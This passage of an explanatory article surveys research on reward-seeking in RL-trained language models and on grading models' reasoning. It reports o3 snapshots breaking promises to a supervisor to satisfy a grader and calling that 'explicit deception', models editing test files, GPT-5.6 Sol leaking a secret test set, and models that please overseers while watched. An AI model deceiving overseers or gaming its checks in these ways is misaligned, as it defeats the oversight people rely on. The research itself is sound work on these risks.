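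They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little.

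The most striking result comes from a test of honesty. A model must promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often two of the snapshots broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
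|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and it then nearly always kept its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Someone who saw only the 9% would think the model valued honesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

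In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, worked out that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and called its plan to make the promise and break it "explicit deception". The lookup tables provided no evidence of this kind. Because the researchers picked out this single transcript, it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

The same method gives more evidence that reward hacking spreads. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often a model used a coding style when the grader supposedly preferred it than when another party did. On short Python tasks, the average difference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the one that had learned to cheat. For another model,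 Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15. The false documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that trick.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually treat a brittle habit by training on more varied tasks. For example, if the coin is sometimes on the left, a model that always runs right will score worse. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well on every task.

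Training can only strengthen a trait that the model sometimes shows. In a simple simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that even a trait correlated with reward couldn't spread if it appeared in none of the sampled actions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar limit in a game where a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes better. If the models had seen enough examples of switching to the hammer, most of them learned from reward when to switch, but if those examples were too rare, reward strengthened their habit of using the key.

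The examples don't have to come from every situation, though. In one training run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its chance of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Similarly, a model could learn to think about the grader on some tasks and then do it on others.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

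An invented example shows why. Suppose a model has a separate trick for each kind of task and one general strategy, which is to work out what the grader wants. Both always earn the reward, but at first the model uses a trick 1,000 times for every time it uses the general strategy. Training consists of 1,000 updates, divided equally among *k* kinds of task. Each update multiplies the weight of one trick by 1.01, and it multiplies the weight of the general strategy by 1.01 on every kind of task. Each trick therefore gets only 1,000/*k* updates while the general strategy gets all 1,000, so training ends with

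$$\frac{\text{general strategy}}{\text{trick}}=\frac{1}{1000}\times 1.01^{\,1000(1-1/k)}$$

| Kinds of task | Use of the general strategy after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 89% |

The amount of training is the same in every row. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, if the training is varied enough.

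The example assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly to other tasks and that the tricks don't carry over at all. Real skills fall somewhere in between. Arithmetic, for instance, is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

More importantly, trying to help the user also carries over from task to task. If it earned as much reward as pleasing the grader, every update would strengthen it too, and the ratio between the two would not change. The variety of tasks can explain why a general motive beats a collection of tricks, but not why that motive is reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness on tasks where the grader rewards something users don't want, such as a lookup table. Adding more tasks with imperfect checks would increase that advantage, while adding tasks with accurate checks would at least not favour reward-seeking.

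### Whether this happens outside the experiments

A sceptic can point out that researchers induced much of this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model how to cheat and then rewarded it for cheating. Højmark and colleagues planted false beliefs, mostly tested short programming tasks, and studied one training run of a model that is now old. They also used snapshots without safety training, which the public doesn't use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most models of the time "pretty well aligned", although he was very worried about future ones.

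These are good reasons not to apply the 87% to a released chatbot, but models have also gamed their graders when nobody had planted a belief. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

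Safety training may not fix this either, because a reward-seeker could pass it by learning what the new grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues think this could make such training less effective, but in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* they list whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question. They think the case for worry is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to do something else later. The belief test can't distinguish such a model from one that wants reward for its own sake, since both follow the grader while they are being watched. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possible motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward, and argues that their risks differ.

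Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, has long warned publicly that AI systems could take over. He is concerned partly because training rewards models for what people can measure, which may not be what people want.

The o3 results fit that concern for at least one real training run. They are little evidence of how likely a takeover is, which also depends on what future models can do and how well people can control them. Repeating the belief test on released models, after safety training and on longer tasks, would help. Højmark and colleagues aren't sure the test will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that the beliefs were planted and hide how it would otherwise behave.

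## Grading the reasoning itself and how that fails

If models can earn reward by luck or by gaming an answer check, the obvious remedy is to grade their reasoning too. Training produces far more solutions than people can read, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. It learns from examples of good and bad steps, which can come from people or an automatic procedure.

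### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had annotators mark 1,560 model-written solutions to school maths problems. Every step before the first major mistake counted as correct and every later one as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. A process reward model was trained to predict these labels. For comparison, an outcome reward model was trained to predict, from the same kind of partial working, whether the final answer would be right.

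They also compared two ways of training the model that solves the problems. One version imitated worked solutions written by people, which they count as process feedback. The other learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Learning from its own correct answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

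The two versions look about equally good when judged by answers alone. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The second version correctly answers 12, but one of its steps reads that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The error rates in the last column are rough because annotators often disagreed. The second version's rate would be 8% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 32% if one was enough.

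Using a reward model to choose among 96 solutions made faulty steps much less common. For the version that imitated people, the share of correct answers with a faulty step fell to 4.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.5% with the process one. The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where bad steps can help produce a good result. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

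Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and found that process labels were clearly better than outcome labels. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. However, they tested only how well each reward model chose among solutions written by a fixed model, so the 78% doesn't show what happens when a model trains on process rewards. The comparison was also uneven at the larger of their two scales. The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, picked at random, while the process reward model learned from human-labelled solutions chosen for being convincing but wrong.

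Process labels also require annotators who understand the work. Uesato and colleagues point out that a company can reward a chip layout for using little power without knowing why it works, but only an expert could grade each design decision.

### Labels from what happens next

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without human annotators. A model continues a partial solution several times, and the label depends on how often the continuations reach the known answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight continuations from each step and tried both a "hard" label, which counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, and a "soft" label, which is the proportion that succeed.

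Both labels still depend on whether final answers are correct. Suppose a solution says the triangle's longest side is 16 cm when it is 13 cm. If one continuation in five silently switches to 13, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight will do so and the false step will be labeled "correct". The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If continuations from a good step succeed only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight will fail and the step will be labeled wrong. The label reflects the model's chances of reaching the correct answer from a step, and those chances can be good even when the step is false.

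Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model chose the best of eight solutions and scored a point if that solution's answer was right. In the second, it had to find the first bad step in a solution or correctly classify the solution as having none.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answer chosen | Score for finding bad steps |
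|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| An AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three graders in opposite orders. The differences on the first test are small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, slightly better than any of the three. The first test is also biased, because a grader may lose a point for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer by luck. Developers who tune their models on that test alone will tend to end up with outcome graders.

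Many of the models that other developers had released by then were close to being outcome graders. In more than 40% of solutions, four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested nine models on solutions with a right answer and a bad step. The models' average rates of finding the bad step ranged from 4% to 38%, and the best model had been trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Zhang and colleagues then trained two models only on solutions where the continuations and an AI judge agreed on where the error was. These models found 54% and 58% of the bad steps, so both still missed more than two in five.

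OpenAI's o1-mini, a general-purpose model with no special training as a grader, was better at finding bad steps than Zhang and colleagues' own models. It scored 87.9 on the second test, while the better of their models scored 78.3.

### When step scores become the reward

A process reward model that makes a few mistakes may still be useful for choosing among finished solutions. Using its scores as a reward is riskier, because training will reinforce whatever the process reward model overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such scores can exploit quirks in the scorer without reasoning any better. Unlike an automatic answer check, which applies a fixed rule, a process reward model is itself trained and has weaknesses of its own.

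Even accurate step scores can encourage bad habits, depending on how developers combine them. Suppose a sound solution has six steps, each scoring 0.98. If the reward is the sum, the solution earns 5.88, and splitting each step into two that also score 0.98 raises this to 11.76 without improving the argument. If the reward is the product, the same split lowers the reward from 0.89 to 0.78, so the model earns more by leaving steps out.

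*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with fixed checks. Each operation in a solution declares the kinds of input and output it has, and a program tests whether the step matches. Persuasive wording can't get a step past such a check. But a step can return the right kind of output and still be the wrong step, just as a pupil can answer a question that needs a number with the wrong number.

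### Graders that also mark themselves

A mark scheme, or rubric, can cover the whole argument instead of scoring each step. Mang and colleagues used one to reduce miracle steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further and trained a grader for complete proofs, which have no final answer to check. The grader, or verifier, lists the problems it finds and then gives 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a mostly sound one with small errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians at the Chinese company DeepSeek had scored sample proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s′*, the verifier earned

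$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Rewarding a verifier only for matching an expert's score is an outcome reward for the grader. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it assumes what it is meant to prove. A verifier that also gives 0, but because it reports an arithmetic error that doesn't exist, earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, a change that checking only its scores for the proofs would have missed, because they were no more accurate than before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

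The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. In training, they had it add a self-assessment to each proof, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The table shows the maximum reward it could receive.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model reports that score | Model claims a perfect proof |
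|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

When the verifier finds a flaw, the model always gets a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for fixing it. But if the verifier wrongly gives a bad proof a score of 1, the model gets the most reward by agreeing with that score.

The best evidence for the method comes from mathematicians who marked the finished model's proofs. They found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it kept revising until a proof passed 64 separate checks or it reached the limit on rounds.

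Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct if the checks are independent. A flaw that the verifier misses 90% of the time would then survive all 64 only about once in 850 proofs. But the same model runs all 64 checks, so a flaw it can't detect will pass every time.

### Whether someone else can finish the argument

Good reasoning should help another person reach the answer. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a reward in *Beyond Correctness*. They cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gave the first part to a smaller model. The first model received a large reward if the smaller model reached the right answer, and a small reward if its own answer was right.

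On a standard set of maths problems, average accuracy was 77.0% with the new reward and 76.2% with ordinary RLVR. Taking the most common of 64 answers gave 84.2% and 82.2%, respectively. On a model from another family, the new reward lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.0% to 45.0% but raised the majority score from 59.8% to 63.4%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reward makes reasoning more consistent, and these results support that.

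Consistent reasoning can still be unsound. If a pupil strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and hands the work to a classmate, the classmate will easily reach the correct answer, 1/4. The smaller model could also ignore a bad step, solve the problem itself, or copy an answer that appears before the cut. Like the labels from continuations, this reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

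Many AI judges compare two responses and pick the better one, and developers use their verdicts to train chatbots. A judge that guesses will be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the better response but gave a flawed critique. On a moderately hard set of maths problems, the same study almost never found right answers with invalid reasoning. It explains that a maths problem has many possible answers, so bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that right answers with invalid reasoning became more common as the problems got harder.

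Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges have the right reasons. They started with comparisons in which human experts had explained their choice, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, usually between three and seven. An AI judge then gave its verdict and five reasons, and another model matched these to the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a single vague reason couldn't earn credit for several. The resulting score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also made:

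$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, *H*ₖ is the number of points the experts made in comparison *k*, and *S*ₖ is how many of those points the judge matched, with partial matches allowed.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags, and broke the limit, but that B didn't mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the experts' four, but none of o3-mini's did. Its reasons included B's emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and it apparently didn't count the characters in either response.

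The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. The two OpenAI models chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than the other's.

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse, although it learned to agree with the experts' choices. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons. This raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. The larger of their two judges averaged 84.6% on two other tests of judging, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone, so better reasons seem to have led to better verdicts on new material.

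Rewarding the judge only for its reasons also failed, because it learned to list good reasons and then give a verdict that contradicted them. Grading the reasoning instead of the outcome is therefore not enough, since the reasoning may then have no connection to the decision.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". "False positive" is a better description, because nothing in their results shows an intention to deceive. Under their measure, a judge loses credit for a sound reason that the experts didn't mention, and a judge that gives five reasons can't cover seven points. More importantly, a judge could score well with an unfaithful explanation, by picking a response on a hunch and then writing down the reasons an expert would give.

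### A faithfulness reward that changed nothing

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward faithfulness directly. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The model reasons before it decides, and the reward was

$$r=\mathbf{1}\{\text{decision correct}\}\times(1+0.3\,d)$$

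where *d* is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus is meant for models whose decisions depend on their reasoning.

The faithfulness bonus made no measurable difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of decision count equally, the untrained model scored 0.536 and a model trained only for correct decisions scored 0.520. Models trained with two versions of the bonus scored 0.549 and 0.500. Changing the random seed for training affected scores more than changing the reward did.

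Dependence on the reasoning didn't increase either. To measure it, Mendi and Bent cut the untrained model's reasoning in half, which changed 27.7% of its decisions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, so disturbing the reasoning in any way pushes it towards speaking. Only the difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, can be due to the content of the first half of the reasoning. After training with the bonus, the difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs, no higher than before.

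The bonus rewarded the wrong thing. A model could earn it if its decision depended on having some text in the space for reasoning, whatever the text said. There are also only two possible decisions, so when the final one is right and the shortened reasoning leads to a different one, the earlier decision must be wrong. The bonus therefore went to models that were still wrong halfway through rather than those that worked out the right decision early.

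With GRPO, the model also couldn't learn from cases where all eight sampled attempts were wrong. Mendi and Bent made the samples more varied and trained for longer, which left far fewer such cases, but performance still levelled off at the same point.

This result comes from one small model on one unusual task, and Yu and colleagues did raise the causal importance of reasoning by rewarding it on puzzles. But the filler test is useful more widely, because any study that cuts or corrupts a model's reasoning and counts how many answers change may be measuring how the model reacts to a disrupted format.

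### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stricter form of process grading. People or models can write a theorem and its proof unambiguously in the programming language Lean. A small core program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Nobody has to estimate the probability that a step is correct, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

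Such a checker would reject the pupil's rule for 16/64. To use the rule, she would have to prove that striking out a shared digit never changes a fraction's value, but 26/63 is a counterexample. She would need another argument, such as 16 × 4 = 64.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematics problems. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), the degree of verification varied by result, and OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes.

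OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three within a day because they contained errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also corrected 14 others in that time (Actu Alt Plus, *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA*, 2026). These 17 are about 2% of the 722, but that isn't an error rate, because one day is too short to find every mistake in that many papers. A reader can easily miss a small slip, such as a wrong sign, on a long page, but a proof checker catches it because the next line no longer follows.

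When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and any extra assumptions in the code, which Lean can list. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Lean treats plain numbers as whole numbers by default, and whole-number division drops the remainder. Both 26/63 and 2/3 then equal 0, so Lean will accept a valid proof that 26/63 = 2/3, even though the statement is false for fractions.

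An expert would notice this mistake immediately, but research problems can depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make a theorem easier than the real problem or even trivial. Reading the statement and its definitions is still usually much less work than reading the whole proof. The reader also has to compare the code with the manuscript, which may include claims that the code doesn't prove or a different argument that contains a mistake.

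A checker also can't show how the model found the proof. The model may have understood the problem, remembered a similar proof, or tried thousands of variations until one passed. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do without a checker. For example, a model could strike out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, then submit a proof based on 16 × 4 = 64. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the same model might still answer 2/3 when a pupil asks it to simplify 26/63.
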